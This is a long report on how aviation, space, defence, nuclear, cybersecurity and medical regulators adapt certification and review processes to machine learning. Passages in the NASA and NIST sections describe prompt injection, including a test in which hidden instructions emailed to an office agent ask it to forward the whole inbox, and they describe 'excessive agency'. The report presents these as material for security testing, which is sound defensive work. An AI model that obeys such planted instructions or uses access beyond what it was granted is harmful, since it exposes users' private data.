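Manufacturers that sell worldwide need more than a process that one regulator worked out with one company. For ordinary software, they rely on DO-178C because both the FAA and EASA accept it. The SAE and EUROCAE committee, which began work in 2019, is drafting the equivalent for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The draft keeps the existing standards and adds a layer between them. Standards for whole systems still apply above the new layer, and DO-178C and its hardware counterpart still apply below it. The layer covers the "machine learning constituent", one or more trained models together with the data processing they need. Engineers set requirements for the constituent, take it through the W-shaped development process and then hand it over as ordinary software or hardware. They must also show that the installed network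 still performs as the trained one did. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that engineers can't check this on a single piece of software or hardware, so they have to do it after integration.

The committee had looked for existing standards and guidelines to borrow from. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared these with the committee's draft list of objectives and found that only three covered more than half of it. The comparison favours the committee because it used the committee's own list, but it suggests that no other industry had a complete method ready.

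The first edition covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, and *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE and EUROCAE's committee, limits it to assurance level C. If the hazard assessment puts a function at level A or B, developers can't use the standard. Of the three versions of the sign detector, the standard would cover the one that reads signs aloud (level D) and the automatic brake (level C), but not the one that helps an aircraft steer itself. Dmitriev and colleagues had already found that existing standards were enough for the level D version. On that evidence, the new standard mainly adds level C and a common method to replace negotiations over each product.

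The document's publication date has moved several times. SAE Update (2024) reported in February of that year that the committee was fine-tuning the text for a ballot. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the document as a draft, now with a target date of December 31, 2026. The working group next meets on December 7. EUROCAE expects worked examples, and a study of what reinforcement learning would require, in June 2027.

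Some of the disagreement behind this is about substance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the deployed network:

- how closely its outputs match the labelled data
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating domain
- how large its errors are likely to be in use, and how confident the developers can be in that estimate
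- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover every valid input

The FAA has a good point, since process evidence is weaker for a network that nobody can read. But measurements are subject to the limits of testing, so the FAA's approach wouldn't by itself allow machine learning at levels A and B. It makes sense to ask for both kinds of evidence because they fail in different ways. A careful process can still produce a bad network, and a good test score can come from an unrepresentative test set.

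### Rules first or projects first

While the committee works on the standard, the two regulators have taken opposite approaches to approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues call EASA's "standards-first" and the FAA's "applications-first".

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people, on a separate scale from the assurance levels, which measure harm. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. The sign reader would probably be Level 1, the automatic brake Level 2, and the self-steering aircraft Level 3. Oversight has to be realistic to be of much use, and EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

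EASA published draft guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and added Level 2 in March 2024. In June 2026, it proposed a third edition that extends the guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic (EASA, 2026). Including these subjects in guidance does not mean that EASA will approve products that use them. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA would at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at assurance level A or B. The agency was handling early applications by setting special conditions for each product, and it expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

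EASA is also turning the guidance into rules. On November 10, 2025, it published a proposal on "AI trustworthiness", which covers assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, EASA had not responded to comments on the first proposal or published the second.

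EASA wrote these rules in response to the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024. The Act amended the EU's main aviation safety regulation, and EASA based its proposal on the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. So an AI-specific law set out what the rules had to address, and the existing aviation regulator drafted them. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the rulemaking group included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

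The FAA prefers to learn from individual products. The first principle in its roadmap is to use existing aviation requirements, processes and methods "except where they are found to be inadequate". The FAA also tells developers to treat AI as a tool and never as a copilot, because a pilot who expects human-like mistakes may misjudge how the system will malfunction. The designer remains responsible for what the system does.

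The roadmap calls frozen models "learned" AI and models that keep adapting in service "learning" AI. Each retrained version of learned AI needs its own safety assurance. For learning AI, developers would have to show that the learning process itself is safe, which the FAA thinks might require new regulations as well as new methods. The agency gave learning AI low priority and expected the subject to remain at an early research stage for more than three years.

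Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one product that has been through the FAA's process. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins chose this function because the pilot can ignore the advice, which puts the function at level D. The company gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what would count as compliance and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", the FAA's usual way of settling questions that its guidance doesn't cover.

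The Collins network shows that existing procedures can handle a neural network, but it was about the easiest case available. It replaced a conventional algorithm that took too much computing power, so engineers could in principle calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. Nobody has an algorithm like that for recognising a temporary airport sign. The FAA plans to study three uses in turn: networks that stand in for equations (as the Collins network does), networks that recognise features of an image, and networks that interpret an aircraft's surroundings.

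The roadmap scheduled papers on specific uses of machine learning for early 2026, but gave no date for the advisory circulars on how all applicants can comply. The FAA estimated in 2024 that agreed methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible in three to five years. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). The reviews cover new aviation technology in general, but machine learning needs this kind of coordination because manufacturers will have to do much of the work twice if the two regulators ask for different evidence.

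### Judging the argument

A committee can only write a detailed list of objectives for a technology it already understands. The FAA and NASA have supported another approach, called Overarching Properties, which a working group developed between 2015 and 2019. It sets out three things that must be true of the product and leaves developers to decide how to show them. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the definitions, which in plainer words are:

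- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, judged against what its users, the safety assessment and the law require.
- Correctness: the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The developer argues from evidence that the product has all three properties (intent, correctness and innocuity), and an assessor decides whether the argument holds. The argument resembles a safety case whose top claims are the same for every product. For the runway-sign detector, the developer could not establish intent while the image requirements left out most of the required distances. Correctness would depend largely on tests. Innocuity would cover unintended functions, such as reporting a sign whenever the detector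 sees a red lorry.

Innocuity is the hardest to show for a neural network, because engineers can't identify which parts of it nobody asked for. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, explores an alternative using a hypothetical level A system, which uses three cameras and neural networks to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Developers would list every way the network component could contribute to a hazard, then counter each one, either in the component or in the system that receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if the three estimates of the aircraft's position disagree for ten cycles in a row.

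Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete. If glare on a wet runway misled all three networks in the same way, their estimates would agree and there would be no announcement. In the version with no human to take over, an announcement would not straighten the aircraft even if there were one. The study is useful for showing how a level A argument could be organised, but it doesn't show that a real network could satisfy one.

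The main objection to Overarching Properties is that they depend more on the assessor's skill. Two assessors with the same checklist will usually agree on whether a developer has completed it, but an assessor reading an argument has to notice what is missing, and a persuasive argument can hide a gap, as the Nimrod's safety case did. The working group tried to reduce this dependence by writing criteria for assessors. Case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in that approach, and the group published the properties without the criteria. Paul and colleagues likewise let the engineers on each project choose how to prove the steps of their argument.

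Daw and Holloway reply that the properties only restate principles behind existing standards, and that their generality suits new technology. Holloway helped create the properties, so he is not a neutral judge, but some of the case studies support him. In one, researchers examined a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft's backup battery. They could show innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness, because they could not establish that the data were representative. The method can therefore expose a weak case as well as support a strong one, at least when careful researchers apply it.

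The objection also assumes that a completed checklist is informative, which is usually true for ordinary software. For a neural network, a completed item such as code coverage may mean very little, and an assessor needs the skill to see that. Checklists therefore require skilled assessors too, although Overarching Properties make the need more obvious. The practical difficulty is finding enough of them. The FAA acknowledged in its roadmap that it can't rely on its conventional aviation experience for AI. By 2024, it had hired a chief AI adviser and "several" certification specialists with AI experience, which is not many for an agency that would have to judge a different argument for each product.

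### Why aviation could afford to wait

The FAA and EASA still decide what may fly, engineers still assess hazards first, and assurance levels still determine how much evidence the engineers need. More than seven years after the committee began work on a replacement method for machine learning, its standard is still a draft. The draft excludes models that keep learning, models trained by trial and error, and all uses at the two highest assurance levels.

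A new AI agency would probably not have solved the technical problem any faster. It would have faced the same untraceable parameters and would also have had to learn how aircraft fail. It might have saved time on procedure, since a single agency can issue a rule without settling 1,800 comments or getting two standards bodies to agree. But manufacturers need approvals that other countries recognise, and much of the committee's slow work aims to secure them.

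Aviation regulators could take this long because they can withhold approval in the meantime. An airliner can't carry passengers with an uncertified neural network at its controls, so the public isn't exposed to the network while the committee debates how to assess it. But EASA notes that some AI applications would make flying safer, and passengers go without those benefits until the agency can approve them. Regulators also have a growing range of AI systems to assess. In September 2026, when EASA had yet to finish its rules for systems that assist pilots, its annual AI conference included sessions on reinforcement learning and large language models.

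## How have space, defence, nuclear and security agencies extended their own processes?

NASA and the US military can't wait as long for a standard as aviation regulators can, because their own projects already use AI and engineers need to know what evidence to bring to the next review. Both have kept their existing rules and added guidance. Nuclear and cybersecurity agencies are doing much the same. Most of the additions are documentation, but some require engineers to run tests that an ordinary software project would not need.

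### Six more documents

NASA's additions are in the online handbook that explains its software rules, NPR 7150.2, to the people who have to follow them. NASA has two AI topics there, 7.25 for software engineering and 8.25 for software assurance. The second, NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, covers everything from small classifiers to agents that use tools. It starts from the position that AI must still satisfy every requirement in NPR 7150.2, including those for design, testing, cybersecurity and configuration control. Projects should then produce at least six more documents:

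- an assessment of whether AI suits the job at all
- an evaluation plan, with benchmarks for the laboratory and for use in service
- reports on where the data came from and how good they are
- an AI safety case covering hazards, safeguards, operating conditions and the remaining risk
- a security threat model, with the results of attacks staged by testers
- a plan for replacing the model or its supplier

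The evaluation plan and the staged attacks require new methods. Engineers have to set pass marks as probabilities, arrange for people to judge outputs that have no single right answer, and keep measuring after release. Testers have to try attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. The data reports mostly extend configuration control to a new kind of item. The safety case combines evidence from other work into one argument. It could still stop a project, because NASA wants reviewers to examine it at the key decision points.

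Separately from the list of documents, NASA advises projects to measure whether human oversight works, for example by recording how often people override the AI and how long they spend on each decision. This is one of the better ideas because someone who approves 500 outputs in a row at two seconds each is probably not checking them, and a plan that only promises "a human in the loop" would not reveal that.

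Nearly all of this is advice, which NASA phrases with "should", while the requirements in NPR 7150.2 use "shall". NASA is planning a new edition, NPR 7150.2E, which would be the obvious place to make some of the advice binding. The topic lists no references, so readers can't tell what experience the advice is based on, and parts of it look weak. A long section recommends measuring a generative model's complexity by features such as its number of layers, but doesn't link these measures to hazards or set limits. Its example is GPT-4, which it says has 96 layers, although OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's architecture.

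### One requirement, reinterpreted

NASA's *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* requires 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage, the condition-by-condition testing that suited the braking rule. Kuhn, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told a nuclear regulators' workshop that this criterion "cannot be used for neural nets". NASA agrees in its AI topic that traditional code coverage does not apply, and says engineers should instead show that each component of the network affects its outputs.

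Suppose the Moon lander's hazard detector were a tiny network with three neurons, *a*, *b* and *c*. It computes a danger score of 2*a* + *b* − *c* and warns when the score is above 3. On one image the neurons output 2, 1 and 1, so the score is 4 and the network warns. Setting *a* to zero lowers the score to 0, and setting only *b* to zero lowers it to 3, so either change cancels the warning. Setting only *c* to zero raises the score to 5, which leaves the warning in place, so the testers need another image to check whether *c* can affect the result. On a second image the outputs are 2, 1 and 2, so the score is 3 and the network doesn't warn. Setting *c* to zero raises the score to 5, and the network warns. With these two images, the testers have shown that each of the three neurons can change whether the network warns.

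This has the same form as the old rule but serves little of its purpose. A network with random weights would usually pass too, and, as with neuron coverage, a neuron's failure would not help reviewers find a missing requirement. NASA also doesn't define "component", which could mean a neuron, a layer or the whole network, and it doesn't say whether the network's answer has to change or only its score. Validating the network on data from outside both the training and the test sets, as NASA also instructs, is much more likely to reveal a fault.

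A project can also ask the technical authorities to waive the shortfall. The handbook describes a precedent. Projects that use VxWorks, a commercial operating system, often can't reach full coverage of it and rely on the vendor's certification, track record and testing. A project that buys a language model might want to make the same argument. But a spacecraft operating system's vendor can show certification from earlier safety-critical uses, and few language model vendors have anything comparable.

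### Advice that pulls two ways

NASA's advice on safety-critical AI is hard to follow because it is inconsistent. In its AI topic, NASA recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical roles unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and risk controls. It later warns that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for such roles. It then tells projects that they "can use AI as safety critical code" if they vet their plan for developing, training and testing it, and can explain why they need AI there and whether anything else checks its actions.

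These statements are compatible, because a safety case requires a convincing argument, not a proof. An official could reasonably accept a neural network paired with a simple run-time monitor. But NASA does not tell the official how much evidence is enough, so two projects with the same network could get different decisions.

The advice on explanation has a similar problem. NASA wants models to be transparent, traceable and testable. A team that took this literally could not use a neural network, since nobody can trace its parameters to requirements. A team that read it more loosely might offer a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced the answer and is among NASA's listed measures of interpretability. The map may show that a boulder influenced the hazard detector's output, but it does not show how the detector will respond to the next boulder.

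Europe's space standards body also issued a handbook on machine learning in November 2024 (ECSS, 2024). It covers failure analysis and "safety cage" designs, which put limits around a network much as a monitor does.

### Testing weapons while they change

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input, and because developers keep changing the system. Testers therefore can't easily generalise from the cases they tried. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had already told the Air Force that its existing test procedures did not translate directly to AI.

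Developmental testing takes place while a system is being designed and built, before troops try it under realistic conditions. The guidebook moves it earlier, into research and prototyping, and gives testers more say over the system's requirements. Testers have always checked that each requirement is testable in principle, but for AI they should also check that someone could carry out the tests.

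Suppose a surveillance drone must recognise ten types of vehicle at least 95 percent of the time, in five kinds of weather, four light conditions and six kinds of terrain. That makes 1,200 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 5 percent takes about 60 trials without a miss, so testing every combination this way would take 72,000 trials. Testers who see this before anyone signs a contract can ask for fewer conditions, a good simulator or a different way of using the drone, whereas those who arrive after the drone is built can only pick a few hundred trials and hope that they are representative.

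The guidebook treats training data as a separate thing to test, before the model and the system that contains it. It also recommends formal methods to supplement physical tests. These are real changes of method, but proofs about networks that interpret images have the same limits in weapons as in other systems.

The most ambitious change is to replace separate test events with continuous testing that carries on after the system enters service. This suits software that changes every few weeks, but it could weaken review gates, which depend on reviewers judging a fixed version on a fixed date. The department wants near real-time dashboards to inform decisions, but commanders using them still need to know which version produced the numbers, and someone still needs the power to stop the next version.

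The department sensibly leaves out AI that follows rules people wrote, which it calls "just software". It cites OMB's memorandum of March 2024 for that boundary, but the memorandum is no longer in force. The guidebook is advice, and the department expected to revise it as methods improved. It also left guidance on testing generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later releases, so this release would give limited help to someone testing an agent built on a language model.

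In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI. The first part is a directive that defence staff must follow. It requires defence organisations to name senior officers who answer for responsible AI, and projects to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The directive is more specific about who is responsible than about how to test a neural network. The American guidebook is easier to ignore, but it covers testing in more detail than responsibility and gives testers more practical help.

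### Security controls that don't depend on the model

The cybersecurity process may be the easiest of these to extend. Before a US official signs an authority to operate, staff rate how much harm a breach of the system could do. They use the rating to select a starting set of controls from NIST's catalogue, then adjust the set to fit the system and put the controls in place. An assessor then tests the controls.

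An overlay is a ready-made adjustment to the list of controls for one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed AI overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. Agencies would use them at the adjustment step. The official would still sign the same kind of authorization, but it would be based on controls that fit AI better.

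The existing catalogue includes a control called least privilege, which limits each user and program to the access it needs. For an agent that sorts an office's email, an overlay might allow the agent to read and file messages but require a person's approval before any are sent. An assessor could test this by emailing the office hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent has no means of sending messages itself, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow them.

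Assessors can test this control without understanding the model, because ordinary software enforces it. NASA asks its projects to look for the same weakness, which it calls "excessive agency", under an existing requirement on security risks. But the control does not stop an agent from filing an urgent safety report under "newsletters". The overlay improves the security decision, but checking that outputs are correct is still left to other reviews, as it always has been with an authority to operate.

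### Seventy-one guides

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked its existing guidance for gaps before writing anything new. The NRC began the work in June 2023 and published the result in October 2024, after an examination of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. These guides describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations and usually go into more detail. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute, which did the analysis, asked three questions about each guide:

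- Can people use AI within the guide's scope?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
- Does the guide give adequate advice on how to evaluate the AI?

The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The largest category covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, which the guides imply a person does. If a guide is written for a technician who inspects a pump every month, it isn't clear whether a camera and a neural network may do the inspection instead. Other gaps concern control-room conditions if nobody is in the room, operator training if AI takes over some controls, and calculations for which a learned model might replace conventional methods. The institute considered the guides on safety-related software adequate but thought they might need a supplement.

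Conflicts with the regulations were rare, because most regulations require that something be done without specifying that a human do it. The clearest exceptions are the rules for calculating emergency core cooling and how well metal resists cracking, which require models based on physics.

The NRC concluded that its framework is "generally sufficient". That fairly describes its legal authority, but the count of 71 is little guide to whether it has the methods to evaluate AI. Many of the gaps are matters of wording, which the NRC could fix quickly without learning how to tell a good network from a bad one. Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, made a similar distinction in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). He thought the regulations were flexible enough to adapt, but said that it "gets a little more nuanced" when someone has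 to verify that an AI system is explainable.

The institute recommended guidance on data quality, tests for rare events, fail-safe design and checking AI predictions. It also proposed a pilot programme and a review of other agencies' work. Its recommendation on fail-safe design says that a system should detect input that differs greatly from its training data, flag anomalous outputs and stop errors from spreading.

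An NRC working group then compared nine options for such guidance (Dennis 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). The group least favoured revising the guides one by one, relying on industry standards, doing nothing or writing new regulations. It preferred documents ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single general regulatory guide on AI, with each subject area choosing what suits it. According to Dennis, without guidance both applicants and evaluators struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

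Progress since then looks slow. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a web page last updated in November, lists as accomplishments a steering committee, a public workshop and a strategic plan, but no new guidance for plant operators. The agency renamed the page after a presidential order on terminology.

### When the rules set only a goal

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has far less wording to correct because its regime is goal-based. The operator must show in a safety case that it has reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, but it can choose how to do so. ONR calls this framework technology neutral.

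Suppose an operator wants to use a neural network to calculate how hot the fuel would get if a cooling pipe broke. In the United States, the regulations call for a physics-based model, so the operator couldn't use the network unless the NRC changed or waived the rule. In Britain, the operator may propose the network and argue for it. An ONR assessor would normally compare that argument with established good practice, but there is very little for AI. British regulators acknowledged this in their conclusions from a 2023 trial, quoted in World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*.

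The British trial was a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone applies for permission. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that American companies asked the NRC to consider one too. The concrete recommendations in ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) include assuming that existing training data are no longer adequate whenever an AI system moves to a new operation or phase, and analysing the hazards of each way of using it. A network trained to sort waste at one site would therefore need new approval before being used at another.

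A second sandbox, which ONR (2026) says took seven months, examined two uses of supervised learning to interpret images. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), ONR found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with the existing framework, and concluded that goal-setting regulation suits AI. These findings give only limited support for relying on that framework, because the project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, it covered only two uses, and ONR stressed that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. A separate team will assess any real application. The report also mentions "a lack of recognised consensus on the appropriate methods of assurance", so nobody yet knows what that team would accept.

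Goal-based regulation therefore removes a legal obstacle but leaves the technical one to the assessor. An assessor can accept a good new method without waiting for a committee, and ONR can ask for extra protection during commissioning and early operation while people learn how the system behaves. But much depends on the assessor's skill, as with aviation's Overarching Properties. Although a rule that demands a physics-based model may exclude a good neural network, applying it doesn't depend on the assessor's knowledge of such networks. ONR listed skills among the main lessons of its sandbox, and regulators are still practising. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international group that worked through a mock safety case for plant-monitoring AI.

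ONR has also paid for help with the missing methods. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the British safety consultancy Adelard, found AI standards too immature to serve as a basis for assessment. It also criticised the many published lists of AI principles, which rarely explain how to apply them in engineering. Adelard proposes turning each principle into a claim, breaking the claim into smaller ones and working out what evidence would support each. That could give assessors something to check, but this work has not yet been done.

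Adelard's draft method for rating risk is further along. It combines the effect of a failure with how easily people or conventional monitors would notice it:

| Failures of the AI are | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Suppose a network reads a temperature gauge that should show 311 degrees. A simple range check will reject a reading of 9,000, but a reading of 291 will go unnoticed until it affects another part of the plant. A conventional risk rating would include how often each error happens. Adelard left frequency out because it may be very hard to estimate for a learned component, especially on inputs unlike its training data. This choice reflects the limits of testing, but it means that an undetectable error that occurs every day gets the same rating as one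 that occurs once in ten years.

Adelard advises ONR to develop and try out techniques on systems with limited control before attempting fully autonomous ones. In March 2026, it judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first phase of the route map.

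## How well have existing processes handled AI in practice?

Reviewers have guidance to follow, but there is much less evidence of how they have reviewed projects that contain AI. The most detailed evidence comes from NASA, whose inspector general (its internal watchdog) has audited how the agency manages AI and, separately, how it runs its project reviews.

### A list that shrank by 84 percent

The NASA Office of Inspector General reported in *NASA’s Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023) that the agency reviewed AI only as part of larger projects. AI in an engineering project was subject to the engineering rules, and AI in a science or IT project to the rules for those fields. For this first audit, which ran from June 2022 to March 2023, auditors read NASA's policies and interviewed officials at headquarters and from three centres. Officials said they had no separate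 process for AI because they wanted to limit "bureaucratic" procedures and promote innovation. They assumed, as McLarney and colleagues had argued in 2021, that existing processes could handle most of what AI required.

The auditors asked whether NASA knew which AI systems it had, not whether that assumption held for an AI system that had passed its reviews. They found that NASA didn't know. The agency used three definitions of AI, in its ethics framework, in a 2022 plan for responsible AI and on an internal website. Only the plan's definition mentioned robots, which could affect whether staff reported software that automates repetitive office tasks. Staff told the auditors they went by their own understanding of the term anyway. An official at one centre suggested letting each project manager decide.

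NASA took two years to compile its first inventory of AI uses, which it submitted to the White House budget office in March 2022. The version it published that October was 84 percent shorter. Officials said they had removed projects that were only planned or proposed. If that explains the whole drop, most entries on the first list described AI that was not yet in place.

The explanation is plausible, but NASA did not keep the data in a central system, so the auditors couldn't reproduce the inventory and had to rely on the versions they received. They thought the lack of a standard definition might also have affected the first list. The 84 percent figure shows that NASA did not have a stable way to count its AI, but not that it lost track of working systems or that any of them were unsafe.

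The auditors' concern about security was also indirect. An earlier audit had found that NASA's fragmented management of information technology exposed it to unnecessary cyber risk, and the auditors reasoned that AI under the same management faced the same risk. More specifically, they found that NASA's records had no category for AI, even though staff begin the process for an authority to operate by categorising the system. If the government introduced extra security controls for AI, NASA would have trouble finding the systems that needed them.

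NASA agreed, at least in part, with all four of the audit's recommendations, and the inspector general has since closed the one that called for a single definition. Progress on the inventory is harder to judge. GAO had separately recommended that NASA include all the required information in it. GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, a web page that tracks its recommendations to the agency, lists this one as open, but the latest entry dates from May 2024, when NASA expected to finish by December. The number of listed uses still depends heavily on the reporting instructions, as the later jump from 18 to 425 showed.

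Other agencies had similar trouble. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency AI inventories it examined for 2022, and two of them included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

Poor records can affect safety even when every project review is sound. If engineers discovered that a widely used image model fails in low light, NASA would need to know which projects use the model, and it couldn't learn that from a review of one project.

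### Seventy-two reviews

If NASA relies on its project reviews to find problems with AI, it matters how well those reviews work. The NASA Office of Inspector General audited the agency's standing review boards in *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025), which covered projects of every kind and did not look at AI separately.

A central office ran the boards until 2015. NASA then disbanded it and gave the job to the mission directorates, which also run the projects. The auditors warned that directorates could now "grade their own homework". In 2022, NASA appointed a chief program management officer to support the process, but that official has a small team and no authority over how the directorates run their boards.

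The auditors chose 30 programmes and projects, with 72 reviews among them, and checked whether people had followed NASA's handbook.

| Step in the handbook | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sign an agreement on the board's role before its first review | Missing for 11 of 30 projects |
| Assess readiness 30 to 90 days before a review | Not done in that period for 22 of 72 reviews |
| Send the board data 100, 60 and 20 days before a review | Records too poor to check for 53 of 72 reviews |
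| Summarise the findings within 48 hours | Late or missing for 29 of 72 reviews |

The data may have arrived on time even where records are missing, and a board may have reached the right conclusion even if its summary was late. The auditors also selected the projects by judgment instead of at random, so these proportions may not hold across NASA. But when they surveyed people who had taken part in reviews, 59 of 125 said that missing or late information had harmed the quality of a review.

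Some answers raised doubts about independence. Five of 23 board chairs said they had felt pressure to change scores or recommendations, most often to soften the wording or alter the scoring. Even if those 23 were a random sample of chairs, the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 44 percent. Twelve of 109 ordinary members reported similar pressure. The auditors tried to check whether NASA had screened members for conflicts of interest, but officials couldn't find many of the records.

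Staffing was a more common complaint. Of 112 respondents, 31 said their regular jobs didn't leave enough time for board work, and 70 of 126 said members didn't get enough training. Nearly half of the chairs and review managers who answered found some roles especially hard to fill. They most often named cost and schedule experts, but some named electrical and systems engineers.

The same boards would have to judge projects that use neural networks, and they would need time to find out where the training images came from and whether the developers had kept the test images separate. A board that has trouble getting a project's budget figures on time will probably have trouble getting the project's training data too. Supporters of reusing existing reviews count the reviewers' independence as one of the main advantages. This audit weakens that claim for the boards, but it did not assess the technical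 authorities.

### An imaginary targeting system

NASA's audits show how people carried out a process, but not whether the written process requires the right evidence about AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined that question for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the procedure the US military uses to buy most custom software.

The study took two invented programs through the pathway's planning phase on paper. One combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other, a conventional program included for comparison, plans fuel-efficient flights. For both, the study checked whether the rules and guidance specified what the buyers should do about five concerns. It rated a concern "explicit" if the documents gave a direct instruction, such as a required section in a plan or an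 event that triggers a decision, "partial" if they covered the subject without enough detail to act on consistently, and "absent" if they offered no meaningful guidance.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents |
| Data and the right to use it | Partial | No minimum standards for origin, labelling or versions |
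| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking a release to its data and model |
| Maintenance | Partial | No set triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required check that people can override the system |

None of the five concerns was absent. The same documents were generally sufficient for the flight planner on all five, which suggests that the gaps come from AI and not from vague rules for software in general.

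Suppose the targeting system recognises 95 percent of vehicles in trials, but a year later the enemy's new camouflage cuts this to 85 percent. The pathway requires a plan for supporting the software, and a White House memorandum on buying AI encourages agencies to write monitoring into their contracts. But neither specifies how far performance may fall before the buyers must retrain the model or seek new approval. If the contractor retrains it, the buyers may treat the new version as a routine software update and skip the checks that a changed model needs.

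Officials at a review gate mainly look for what the rules require. If no required document has a section on falling performance, a plan that ignores the problem will look complete. A knowledgeable official may still ask about it, but others may not, so good guidance can exist and have no effect. Even the explicit rating for testing depends on buyers finding and using supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. Buyers who don't may plan only tests suited to ordinary software.

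Fixing most of these gaps doesn't require new science. Engineers know how to record which data and model went into each release, and the pathway could require them to do so. Setting a threshold for retraining a model is harder, because it depends on how many errors the mission can tolerate, but the pathway could still require each program to choose a threshold and defend it. Lugo and Davis recommend putting such requirements into an AI branch of the existing pathway instead of creating a separate pathway.

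Their study examined documents, so it can't show what happens in real programs, where a skilled program office might fill every gap itself and a poor one might neglect even explicit instructions. Only one of the two researchers assigned the ratings, because he had experience with military purchasing, and another expert might have rated some concerns differently. They also didn't look past the planning phase.

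### Recalled medical devices

Medical device recalls provide evidence about AI products already in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether recalls of FDA-cleared AI devices were linked to a lack of clinical validation or to the maker being publicly traded. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that the study covered 950 devices authorized up to November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6 percent, had a total of 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function.

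Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, but they may also differ from validated devices in age, purpose and how many hospitals use them. This comparison is still better evidence than the remark by the study's lead author that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials, since few AI devices of any kind go through trials.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) similarly found that, among 903 devices, those with missing information about supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. But a maker may have tested a device without publishing the results, so missing information doesn't necessarily mean that no study was done. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate about 3.3 times as high, but the plausible range of 0.97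 to 10.71 includes no difference.

The FDA clears most AI devices through its 510(k) route, which is for products that resemble one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the maker must show "substantial equivalence" to the older product but does not have to test the new one's clinical effectiveness on future patients. The older product may have had little clinical testing itself, so a new device can be cleared without strong clinical evidence for either.

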